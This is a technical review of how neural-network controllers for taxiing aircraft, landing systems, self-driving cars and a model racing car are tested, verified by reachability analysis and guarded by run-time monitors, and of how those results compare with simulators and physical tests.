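In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) estimate the outcome from every starting state at once instead of searching for individual runs. Their case study is a taxiing aircraft with a convolutional network and a 10 m limit. They describe the aircraft by its cross-track error, heading and position along the runway.

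They divide each of the three variables into 101 values, which gives about 1.03 million states. At each state, they render one X-Plane image, run the network once and store the steering command. They then work backwards in time. In discrete steps, the calculation is

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min\big(10 - |p|,\; V_k(s')\big), \qquad V_0(s) = 10 - |p|,$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under the stored command. $V_k(s)$ is the robustness score of a run of $k$ steps from $s$, and a negative value means that the aircraft leaves the runway.

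The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every state would take 67.5 days, mainly because each run renders its own images and passes them through the network. The main advantage of the method is the complete map, because a random search can find a single failure faster. The random search needed an average of 145 runs to hit one of the rare failures described below, which takes about 15 minutes at six seconds per run.

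The map is an approximation, not a proof, because states between grid points take their values from neighboring grid points, and the network might respond differently to the images at those states. The taxiing proof based on a trained image generator avoids this problem by bounding the network's response over each whole cell.

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed a map with perfect estimates. Failures that appear on both maps are unavoidable with this controller, and the others are due to the network. Many of the failures due to the network start near the edges, where an aircraft pointing outward sees little of the runway. More of them start to the right of the centerline, because the camera is on the right wing and has a better view from the left.

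At 110 m along the runway, the map showed an unusually large group of failures. The network treated a painted strip at the side of the runway as the centerline and steered toward it. When the researchers covered the strip with a pavement-colored patch in the images, the aircraft completed its run. It also completed the run at night, when the strip was too dark to see. At 190 m, however, the network could not detect the centerline at night, and the aircraft left the runway from a state that was safe in the morning.

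Chakraborty and Bansal had to identify these causes by hand. The grid also requires much more computation as variables are added. The analysis of an indoor robot with five state variables took 6.5 days.

### Using the map to prevent failures

In the sequel, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replace the grid with a network that learns the values in the map. They train one network for each of five runways. Each network's inputs include the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the sky (clear or overcast). The analysis took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 19 hours for a grid.

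Neither overcast skies nor the aircraft's evening shadow changed the map much. In Fremont and colleagues' results, however, shadows caused many failures. The two studies tested different networks, so a weakness found in one taxiing network need not exist in another.

Chakraborty and colleagues use the map to train a detector that recognizes dangerous images. They label an image as a failure if the map predicts that the aircraft will leave the runway from the state where the image was taken. Labels based on the size of the estimation error would be less useful, because some large errors were harmless and some small ones led to failures. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), took its labels from a grid.

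The researchers trained the detector on 240,000 morning and night images of three runways, then tested it on 120,000 evening images of those runways and two new ones. They used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold, aiming to catch 99.5% of failure images. The detector caught 99.2% on average and 98.1% on one of the new runways in clear weather. Conformal prediction's guarantee does not cover these tests, because the calibration images included no evening images and no images of the new runways. The stricter threshold also lowered the detector's average accuracy from 94.3% to 89.8%. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, it misclassified about 28% of clear-weather images, and almost all of these errors were false alarms.

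When the detector raises an alarm, the system slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s per image until the detector classifies an image as safe. This reduced the share of the map from which the aircraft leaves the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. Slowing the aircraft may only have delayed some failures beyond the ten seconds the map covers. At the reported rate of 25 images per second, an aircraft with constant alarms would still be moving at 2.5 m/s after ten seconds.

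Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained the taxiing network with failure images from one runway. The unsafe part of the map shrank by 20%, and the average estimation error on a different runway, at Atlanta, fell by 10%. But the retrained network did worse than the original from some starting states at Atlanta. It also still failed where another runway joined from the right, because the added images showed no such junction.

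### Falsification of a landing approach

In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023, first presented in 2021), Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues apply falsification to the last 800 m of a landing approach. A simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, a small twin-engine airplane, lands at Ann Arbor in X-Plane with no wind. A neural network finds the runway in the image, other software locates the runway's corners by comparing the image with stored reference pictures, and a solver computes the aircraft's position and orientation.

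The approach must meet five requirements until the aircraft is about 5 m above the ground. Three limit the aircraft's forward, sideways and vertical speed, and two limit its sideways position and height. Shoouri and colleagues checked recordings of two real flights, one by an airliner and one by a small Cessna, against these requirements. Both flights broke the forward-speed limit at some point, so a violation in the simulator does not necessarily mean an unsafe landing. The researchers suggest that sensor noise may be the reason and say the limits are rough estimates.

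The sideways limit has the opposite problem. It allows a deviation of 2°, measured from a point 3,048 m beyond the start of the runway. At the start of the runway, an aircraft could therefore be 106 m to one side, about to land on the grass, and still meet the requirement, so a search based on this limit alone would not detect it.

The search tool, Breach, first tested the controller without the camera. It added noise to one true value at a time, and the researchers increased the noise until Breach found a violation. They then compared these limits with the errors of the vision system:

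| Quantity | Noise tolerated in the search | Average error of the vision system |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 6.5 m | 0.28 m |
| Roll | 2° | 0.07° |
| Yaw | 2.5° | 0.04° |
| Pitch | 6° | 0.06° |
| Height | 16% of height above touchdown | 0.69 m |

The margins look generous except for height. At 5 m above the ground, 16% is only 0.8 m, barely more than the vision system's average error. Using a barometer for height reduced that error to 0.03 m.

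The tolerated values are also less certain than they look, because Breach tried only five samples at each noise level. If one noise sequence in five caused a violation, five random samples would miss it about a third of the time. Breach also disturbed only one quantity at a time, while a real vision system makes several errors at once.

With the camera in the loop, the aircraft met all five requirements when it started on the correct glide path. Shoouri and colleagues then tested a grid of 441 starting positions up to 10 m above, below or to either side of that path. At 800 m from the runway, the deviations differed slightly from those on the grid because the aircraft had already flown part of the approach.

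With exact position data, the aircraft tolerated sideways deviations from −6 to 7 m and vertical deviations from −9 to 8 m. With the camera, the ranges shrank to −4 to 6 m sideways and −7 to 6 m vertically, about 41% less area. The boundary between success and failure also blurred, because similar starts could produce different vision errors. Most violations involved sideways speed or descent rate. In the worst failures, the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the camera's view, and the vision system could no longer provide a usable position.

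## From simulation to physical vehicles

A track test with a full-size car helps to show whether failures found in a simulator recur on the real vehicle, and a study with a small-scale racing car helps to show whether a controller proved safe in a model also behaves safely outside it. Both cars detected obstacles with LiDAR, which avoids the problem of rendering realistic images, so agreement between model and reality may be harder to achieve with a camera.

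### Simulated failures on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic and VerifAI, the tools used in the simulated TaxiNet tests, to choose their track tests. They tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source self-driving system. In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts across the road, pauses partway and then continues.

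The researchers built a simulated copy of the test site from laser scans and photographs. They varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 s), how far the pedestrian walks before pausing (4 to 7 m), and how long the pause lasts (1 to 3 s). The center of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the center of the pedestrian. Because the front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's center and each side is 0.95 m away, a violation at the front is nearly a collision, while one at the side can leave more than a meter of space.

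Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% broke the requirement. The researchers plotted the results and picked seven cases to test on the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but had settings close to those of failing runs, and two had passed, as had all the runs with similar settings. They left out another group of failures, in which the pedestrian sets off late, because it was harder to reproduce with the track equipment. On the track, a motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

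| Case | Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Failed | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | Failed | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | Passed, near failures | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | Passed, near failures | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | Passed, near failures | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
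| S1 | Passed clearly | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | Passed clearly | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The cases that failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), including one collision. The cases that passed were safe in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). These percentages are shares of runs, although Fremont and colleagues present them as shares of test cases. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulator helped to find dangerous tests. The percentages are much less certain, because five unsafe runs in eight are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 91%, at 95% confidence.

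The choice of test cases matters because track tests take a lot of time and labor. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete around 25 runs. At the simulated failure rate of 2%, 25 randomly chosen cases would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one failing case.

The simulated distance was a poor guide to any single physical run. Case M3 had a larger margin in simulation than S1, one of the clearly safe cases, yet on one run the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy. Some of this variation arose because the platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person triggered it by hand when a countdown ended.

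To remove that source of error, the researchers simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the timings from the track. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two runs in position or timing. A value of 1 can mean that the runs differ by 1 m at one point, or that one lags the other by 1 s. The average value between a real run and its simulations was between 5 and 11. Between simulations with identical settings, it was still between 1 and 4. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation must come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation is not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

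The researchers replayed the recordings to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo's planning software alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the collision involved a perception failure, in which the software did not detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. The evidence that simulated failures carry over to physical vehicles therefore mostly concerns planning.

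With a camera, unrealistic images can add failures that exist only in the simulator, as happened in *Cam2Sim*.

### Proofs for a model racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified steering networks for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car like the one that carried Jackson and colleagues' lane monitor. They then used the networks to steer the real car. The car follows a hallway around a right-angle turn at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 m/s. Ten times a second, a network takes in a set of LiDAR distances and returns a steering angle of up to 15° left or right.

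The sensor model uses the same geometry as Sun and colleagues' LiDAR robot, in which each reading is the shortest distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the shortest path to the wall. That robot's scanner kept a fixed heading, but the racing car turns, so the angle changes with the state. If the wall is 0.75 m away, turning the car by 1° changes the reading by about 0.1 mm for a ray that points straight at the wall, but from 4.32 to 4.79 m for a ray that goes from 80° to 81°. A little uncertainty in the car's heading can therefore make the network's input very uncertain. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to account for both cases.

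The verifier, Verisig, requires smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The networks use the hyperbolic tangent, which is the solution of a simple differential equation. If $y$ starts at 0 and follows

$$\dot y = x\,(1 - y^2),$$

then after one unit of time $y$ equals $\tanh x$. Verisig uses this kind of relationship to rewrite the whole network as a system that evolves over time. A standard reachability tool, Flow*, can then analyze the network together with the car's equations of motion.

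The car had to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls during a seven-second run, which takes it through the turn and into the next hallway. It could start anywhere in a range 20 cm wide. Ivanov and colleagues divided this range into 0.5 cm pieces and verified each separately to keep the over-approximation small. If that failed, they tried 0.2 cm pieces and then 0.1 cm pieces.

Ten of the twelve networks trained to read 21 LiDAR rays were proved safe. The other two results were inconclusive because the analysis did not finish within ten hours on the smallest pieces. The largest input with a reported success was 41 rays, using a network with two layers of 64 neurons, although 2 of the 100 pieces were still undecided after 24 hours. The analysis failed for a larger network with 41 rays and for both networks with 61. A full scan from this LiDAR has 1,081 rays, so the limit of about 40 is less than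 4% of the available data.

Bounding the networks took only about a tenth of the computing time, and the rest went to the car's motion and the sensor model, so the networks were not the main obstacle.

### Hallway runs and missing laser readings

Ivanov and colleagues drove the car with all twelve 21-ray networks, including the two without a proof, in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They ran each network ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3 m margin in the proof. The table groups the runs by the size of the pieces that the proof required.

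| Result of verification | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Inconclusive | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to remaining sensor faults and conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behavior when the real environment resembles the model. The runs don't support a correlation, because the two networks without a proof did at least as well as the ten with one. The runs do suggest that the model was realistic in this hallway. In a separate test with the car stationary, more than 90% of the readings from rays that returned properly were within 5 cm of the model's prediction.

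In the unmodified hallway, only 72 of 120 runs were safe. One network crashed the vehicle in all ten of its runs, although Ivanov and colleagues had proved it safe from every position in the starting range. The proof was correct under its assumption that every laser ray returns the distance to the wall. However, a reflective surface can send the beam elsewhere, and the reading then looks as if there were no wall in that direction. A network that receives several such readings at a turn may steer into the wall.

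The networks that were easiest to verify were safe in 74% of runs in the unmodified hallway, compared with 40% for the others. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network is more sensitive to its input. The training method could explain the difference equally well. Six of the seven networks in the first row of the table came from TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for more stable training than its predecessor, DDPG. The seventh came from DDPG and completed only two of its ten runs. Overall, the TD3 networks were safe in 50 of 60 runs and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60.

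After seeing the crashes, the researchers added similar faults to the simulator by removing five rays at random near the turn. With these faults, the four networks they report on were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real hallway, the same networks had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The simulator could reproduce the failures reasonably well, but only after the researchers had learned from the real car which fault to simulate. Attempts to train a network that tolerates the missing rays failed, so they had no robust controller to write a new proof for.

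### Run-time assurance for TaxiNet

Work on TaxiNet addressed the gap between model and aircraft differently, through run-time assurance. Because nobody can fully verify the network, this approach adds monitors that can slow or stop the aircraft. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents a demonstration developed in a program of the US defense research agency DARPA.

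Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor finds the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it can correct the GPS monitor's position.
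- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and serves as the last resort.

Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when to resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

The system predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now. Suppose it taxis at 5 m/s, points 5° away from the centerline and can brake at 1 m/s². It would stop in 12.5 m and drift 1.1 m sideways. At half the speed, it would stop in 3.1 m and drift 0.3 m. Slowing down therefore gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

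Software used formal specifications to generate the parts that select a monitor and issue the commands, along with a proof that those parts are correct. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the monitors' estimates. Cofer also asks whether the monitors and the backup behavior can be easier to verify than the network they guard.

To provoke failures, the demonstration used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer does not say whether these runs took place in a simulator or on an aircraft. Collins Aerospace, which led the work, states only that the demonstration used Boeing's "Deep Taxi" platform and a learning component with a simulated defect.

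In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) built a monitor for a taxiing network that reads wing-camera images of the same size as TaxiNet's. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) later call such a wing-camera system TaxiNet. The monitor uses the image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent motion to estimate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centerline, and forecasts this probability about two seconds ahead. If the chance of being outside this limit reaches 30%, the monitor no longer classifies taxiing as assured, and the system can slow or stop the aircraft.

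The monitor was most useful when conditions differed from the training data. When a network trained in clear weather was tested under an overcast sky, its own estimates revealed 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was beyond 2 m, while the monitor caught 99%. But the monitor also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. All these results come from a commercial flight simulator. Asaadi and colleagues also deployed a display for a safety observer crew, but they report no runs with a physical aircraft.

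Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real airplane. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that a Cessna Caravan demonstrated a machine-learning taxi system at NASA's Ames Research Center, in a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on how to regulate such systems. Boeing (2025) describes taxi tests at Ames with a pilot at the controls and digitally re-created airport activity. Engineers in a trailer transcribed air traffic control instructions and sent them to the aircraft, where the crew confirmed them.

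The tests used a real Caravan on a real runway, but the traffic around it was simulated. Boeing developed both the Caravan's system and TaxiNet, but that does not make them the same system, so these tests cannot confirm or refute the proofs and simulated failures published for TaxiNet. A pilot who can correct the steering also changes the closed loop, so a test of those results would have to record what the aircraft does when nobody intervenes.

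## What the models leave out

A closed-loop proof covers every run its model allows, so it applies to the real vehicle only if the model allows everything the vehicle can do. Modeling shortcuts that add behaviors the vehicle lacks make the proof harder to complete but do not weaken it. If a shortcut leaves out behaviors the vehicle has, the proof does not cover them.

### Extra behaviors and missing behaviors

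The taxiing proof in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* covers impossible sequences of images as well as realistic ones. Its image generator has two latent variables to capture differences that depend on the distance along the runway, such as whether the image shows a centerline dash or the gap between two dashes. As a real aircraft rolls forward, dashes and gaps pass in a fixed order. In the proof, the latent variables can take any allowed value at every step, so every image in a run could show a gap.

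The proofs for the model racing car leave out the laser rays that reflective surfaces deflected in the real hallway.

If a model includes behaviors that the real system lacks, a counterexample found in it may never happen in reality. If the model only leaves behaviors out, its counterexamples are real, but a search of the model can miss other failures.

A trained image generator leaves out some images that the real camera would produce and adds others that it would not. The extra images do not make up for the missing ones, because the network may respond quite differently to the missing images.

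### The assumptions compared

The first table compares how eight of the case studies represent the camera and the scene. For the braking car, the table covers the color version that Akinwande and colleagues analyzed.

| Case | Image | Variation in the scene | Link to a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyTaxiNet proof | 8 × 16, gray | 200 m of one runway | Distance from simulator frames to the nearest generated images |
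| TaxiNet simulator search | Wing-camera view from X-Plane | 2,000 m of one runway, time of day, clouds, rain | Realism of X-Plane |
| TaxiNet Markov chain | 360 × 200, color | Whatever the 11,108 test images contain | Error counts on those images |
| *NNLander-VeriF* landing | 16 × 16, black and white | None | Pinhole-camera geometry |
| AutoLand landing | Simulator view, reduced to runway keypoints | Ambient light and sun angle | 40,000 sampled estimates |
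| CamVerif drone | 49 × 49, color | None | Geometry of the scene model |
| LaneNet car | 512 × 256, color | Two, four or six lanes, day or dawn | At least 300 simulator images per region |
| Braking car | 32 × 32, color | Height of the sun | Pixel errors on 50 other simulated drives |

The second table covers motion and time. A dash means that the study does not fix a value.

| Case | Motion | Noise | Images | Discretization | Time covered |
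|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyTaxiNet proof | Constant 5 m/s | None | 1 per second | 128 × 128 cells | No limit |
| TaxiNet simulator search | X-Plane's aircraft | None added | – | None | 30 s |
| TaxiNet Markov chain | Fixed moves between bands | Independent reading errors | 1 accepted image per move | 15 states | 29 moves |
| *NNLander-VeriF* landing | Constant 25 m/s | None | 10 per second | 4,096 regions | 2 s |
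| AutoLand landing | Aircraft with six state variables | Perception error within a sampled bound | About 1,000 per approach | Splits where needed | Whole approach |
| CamVerif drone | Fixed steps without turning | None | 1 per step | Splits where needed | 12 steps in most road scenes |
| LaneNet car | Constant 2.8 m/s | Perception error within a computed set | 10 per second | Up to 160 regions | 1 step |
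| Braking car | Straight line | None | 20 per second | 100 × 100 cells | 11.9 s |

Most of the links in the first table lead to a simulator, not to a physical camera. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, and they present their method as an addition to simulation and testing. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues review the available techniques in a survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*.

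### A taxiing proof and a search that found failures

The 2021 taxiing proof shows that a network keeps an aircraft on the runway, while Fremont and colleagues found that a taxiing network often fails. The two results are compatible because they concern different networks, images and requirements.

The generator in the proof was trained on frames from a 200 m stretch that starts about 300 m down the runway. The simulator search covered 2,000 m and found failures at about 1,450 m, where another runway crosses. Even if both studies used the same runway and measured from the same end, the crossing is about 950 m beyond the stretch in the proof. The search also found failures in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow moves across the image. The 2021 study leaves other times of day and weather conditions to future work.

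The image processing would not remove such a shadow. It shifts the brightness of every frame so that the pixels average 0.5, which cancels an even change in light, but a shadow that darkens one side of the image still changes the pattern the network receives. The larger network's failure does not prove that TinyTaxiNet would also fail, and nobody has published a test of TinyTaxiNet in that situation.

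The requirements differ too, with a limit of 10 m from the centerline in the proof and 1.5 m in the search.

The proof has no time limit, but at 5 m/s the aircraft crosses the 200 m stretch of runway in 40 seconds. If it starts at the beginning of the stretch, it has time to converge toward the centerline, since the computed set stops changing after 16 seconds, or 80 m. After 40 seconds, the proof applies only if the rest of the runway produces images like those from the first 200 m.

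To extend the proof to the failures found in the search, researchers would need a generator trained on frames with crossings and shadows. Before training one, they could quickly measure how far each failing frame is from the nearest image the current generator can produce, as the recall measure does for training frames. If the distance is large, the current proof does not cover that frame.

If crossing frames were simply added to the training data, the modeled aircraft could see a crossing in every image for the rest of the run, because the latent variables can change freely. The proof would probably fail because of this impossible situation. Including the distance along the runway as a third state variable would prevent that, but the analysis would take far longer. The runway would have to be divided into slices shorter than the roughly 5 m that the aircraft rolls between images. Otherwise,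 rounding to whole cells would let the modeled aircraft stay at the crossing forever. With 4 m slices, 2,000 m of runway would need 500 copies of the present grid, or about 8 million cells. At the 11 seconds per cell of Cai and colleagues' one-step method, the analysis would take almost three years on one machine.

The search could test the proof more easily. Researchers would have to run TinyTaxiNet in the simulator on the same 200 m of runway as in the proof, with the same lighting, starting states and 10 m limit. The 2021 study includes a small version of this test, in which simulated aircraft started from nine positions across the runway and steered using actual X-Plane frames. All nine stayed on the runway and converged toward its center. If a larger search found an aircraft that left the runway from a cell marked safe, and the proof contained no mistake, either the generator could not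 produce one of the simulator's images or the aircraft moved in a way the equations do not allow.

It is hard to decide in advance which variations to include. Fremont and colleagues at first varied the position and appearance of a tire mark on the runway, but dropped this variation because it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. They identified the crossing and the shadow as causes only after examining the failures.

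### Motion without forces

The taxiing and lane-keeping equations are kinematic, meaning they calculate motion from speed and direction and leave out forces. In them, the wheels roll exactly where they point, without slipping, and the speed never changes. They also leave out wind and steering delay.

Tire slip probably matters little for the taxiing aircraft. At 5 m/s with its wheels turned 3.7°, it follows a circle with a radius of 77 m, so the sideways acceleration is 25/77 = 0.32 m/s², about 3% of gravity. Dry pavement easily provides that much grip, although ice might not.

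Wind could matter more. If a steady crosswind turned the aircraft's nose by 1° every second, the controller would have to steer 1° the other way to hold a straight course. Its steering law returns 0.74° for each meter of offset, so the aircraft would settle 1/0.74 = 1.35 m from the centerline even if the network made no errors. That is well within the runway but close to a 1.5 m limit.

A proof can include such effects as bounded disturbances. Akinwande and colleagues write one step of a general system as

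$$s' = s + \big(F(s) + B\,u + \epsilon\big)\,\delta, \qquad \epsilon \in E,$$

where $F$ describes the motion without control, $B\,u$ is the effect of the command, and $\delta$ is the time step. The disturbance $\epsilon$ can take any value in the set $E$ at every step. In both of their case studies, taxiing and braking, $E$ contains only zero.

For the crosswind, $E$ would let the heading change by up to 1° per second in either direction. In the earlier example of the taxiing cell about 5 m from the centerline, the estimates can be wrong by up to 0.5 m in offset and 0.5° in heading. With the crosswind, the cell's range of headings after one second would extend 1° further at each end, and its range of offsets 4 cm further. The cell would have 27 successors instead of 15. The method can handle this, but the computed sets would be larger and more starting cells might be inconclusive.

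In Fremont and colleagues' search, X-Plane calculates the aircraft's motion, so the results do not depend on the two taxiing equations. But wind was not one of the six parameters they varied.

The braking model omits changes in grip. In the model, full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², which requires a braking force of about 80% of the car's weight. From 20 m/s, the car stops in about 25 m. On a slippery road that allowed only 5 m/s², it would need 40 m.

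The published proofs depend even more on the car's deceleration without braking. Without braking, the modeled car stops from 10 m/s in about 20 m. A real car that lost only 1 m/s every second would need 50 m. For more than half of the grayscale cells that Akinwande and colleagues proved safe, the proof relies on this constant alone.

The model also applies each braking command immediately. If the brakes took 0.2 s to respond, a car at 20 m/s would travel another 4 m, or almost seven grid cells. An exact model of that delay would have to store the last four commands, which would add four state variables. It would be simpler to let the braking force take any value for the first 0.2 s. This adds behaviors the car may not have, but keeps the proof valid.

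Of the camera-based proofs described here, the one for the braking car in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* comes closest to including uncertain dynamics. The car's state includes its brake strength and its deceleration without braking, so a proof covers a range of values for both.

### Bounding perception errors with conformal prediction

Another approach replaces the camera surrogate with measurements of the perception network's error during actual runs. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* because geometric surrogates do not easily capture unexpected effects such as laser reflections, and because it is unclear whether learned image surrogates represent the real world correctly.

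Their method uses conformal prediction, the ranking technique that can treat a whole landing flight as one sample. Suppose someone records 19 runs of a vehicle and notes the largest perception error in each. The largest of these 19 numbers is 0.6 m. A new run makes 20. If all 20 come from the same source, each is equally likely to contain the largest error, so the chance that the new run exceeds 0.6 m is at most 1 in 20. The bound of 0.6 m therefore holds throughout a new run with at least 95% probability. For $N$ recorded runs and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$, the bound is the error with rank

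$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up.

The bound assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. A shadow that stays in view for many images does not violate this assumption, because the whole run counts as one sample. But if the recorded runs took place in daylight and the new one takes place at night, the assumption fails and the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

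Waite and colleagues divide the state space into $M$ regions so that large errors in one region don't loosen the bound everywhere. Each region has its own bound, which may fail with probability at most $\alpha/M$. If there are two regions and the overall limit $\alpha$ is 5%, each bound may fail with probability at most 2.5%, which requires at least 39 runs instead of 19. The chance that either bound fails is then at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

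A reachability tool carries these error bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The result is a closed-loop guarantee:

$$P\big(s_k \in R_k \text{ for every } k = 0, \dots, T\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha.$$

If none of the sets $R_k$ touches the unsafe region, a new run is safe with at least 95% probability.

The test system was MountainCar, with grayscale images of 400 by 600 pixels and runs of 90 steps. A convolutional network estimated the car's position, while the controller received the true velocity. In their longer follow-up study, Geng and colleagues used 500 runs to choose the regions, another 1,500 to compute the bounds, and 2,000 to test them. The table gives their results with the permitted failure probability divided equally among the regions. The sizes are in the same units as the car's position, which has a range of 1.8.

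| Error bounds | Largest reachable set | Sum over all steps | Computing time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 0.456 | 9.845 | 116 h | 95.1% |
| Four regions | 0.168 | 5.266 | 107 h | 95.4% |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 4.360 | 256 h | 95.2% |
| Bounds that vary with time (smallest sets) | 0.177 | 5.508 | 48 h | 94.2% |

Using more regions gave smaller reachable sets, but the analysis with seven regions took five times as long as the one with time-based bounds. A reachable set that overlaps two regions splits into branches with different error bounds, and the tool has to follow each branch. Giving some regions a larger share of the permitted failure probability changed the results only slightly. The 94.2% in the last row is consistent with the 95% guarantee, because the guarantee is an average over the possible sets of recorded runs and the test sample is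 also limited.

The images in these runs were blurred, although the perception network had trained only on sharp images with different levels of contrast. The bounds covered this condition, which was new to the network, because they were based on recorded runs with the same blur as the test runs. The experiment does not show what happens when the images change after the recordings.

The guarantee also applies to a randomly drawn start, so a 95% guarantee could hold even if the car failed every time from 5% of its starting positions. The taxiing and braking proofs, however, cover every start in a cell they mark as safe.

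High confidence requires many runs. Even with a single region, a 99.9% bound needs at least 999 runs, and a bound that fails at most once in a million runs needs 999,999. Each run also needs an independent record of the vehicle's true state, which a simulator supplies automatically but a test on a real runway does not.

The bounds apply only to the controller that produced the recordings, since a different controller may take the vehicle to other states. They also cover only perception errors. Waite and colleagues say their framework can include disturbances in the vehicle's motion, but they assume none for simplicity. They leave to future work how to extend a guarantee from a simulator or laboratory system to the vehicle in use.
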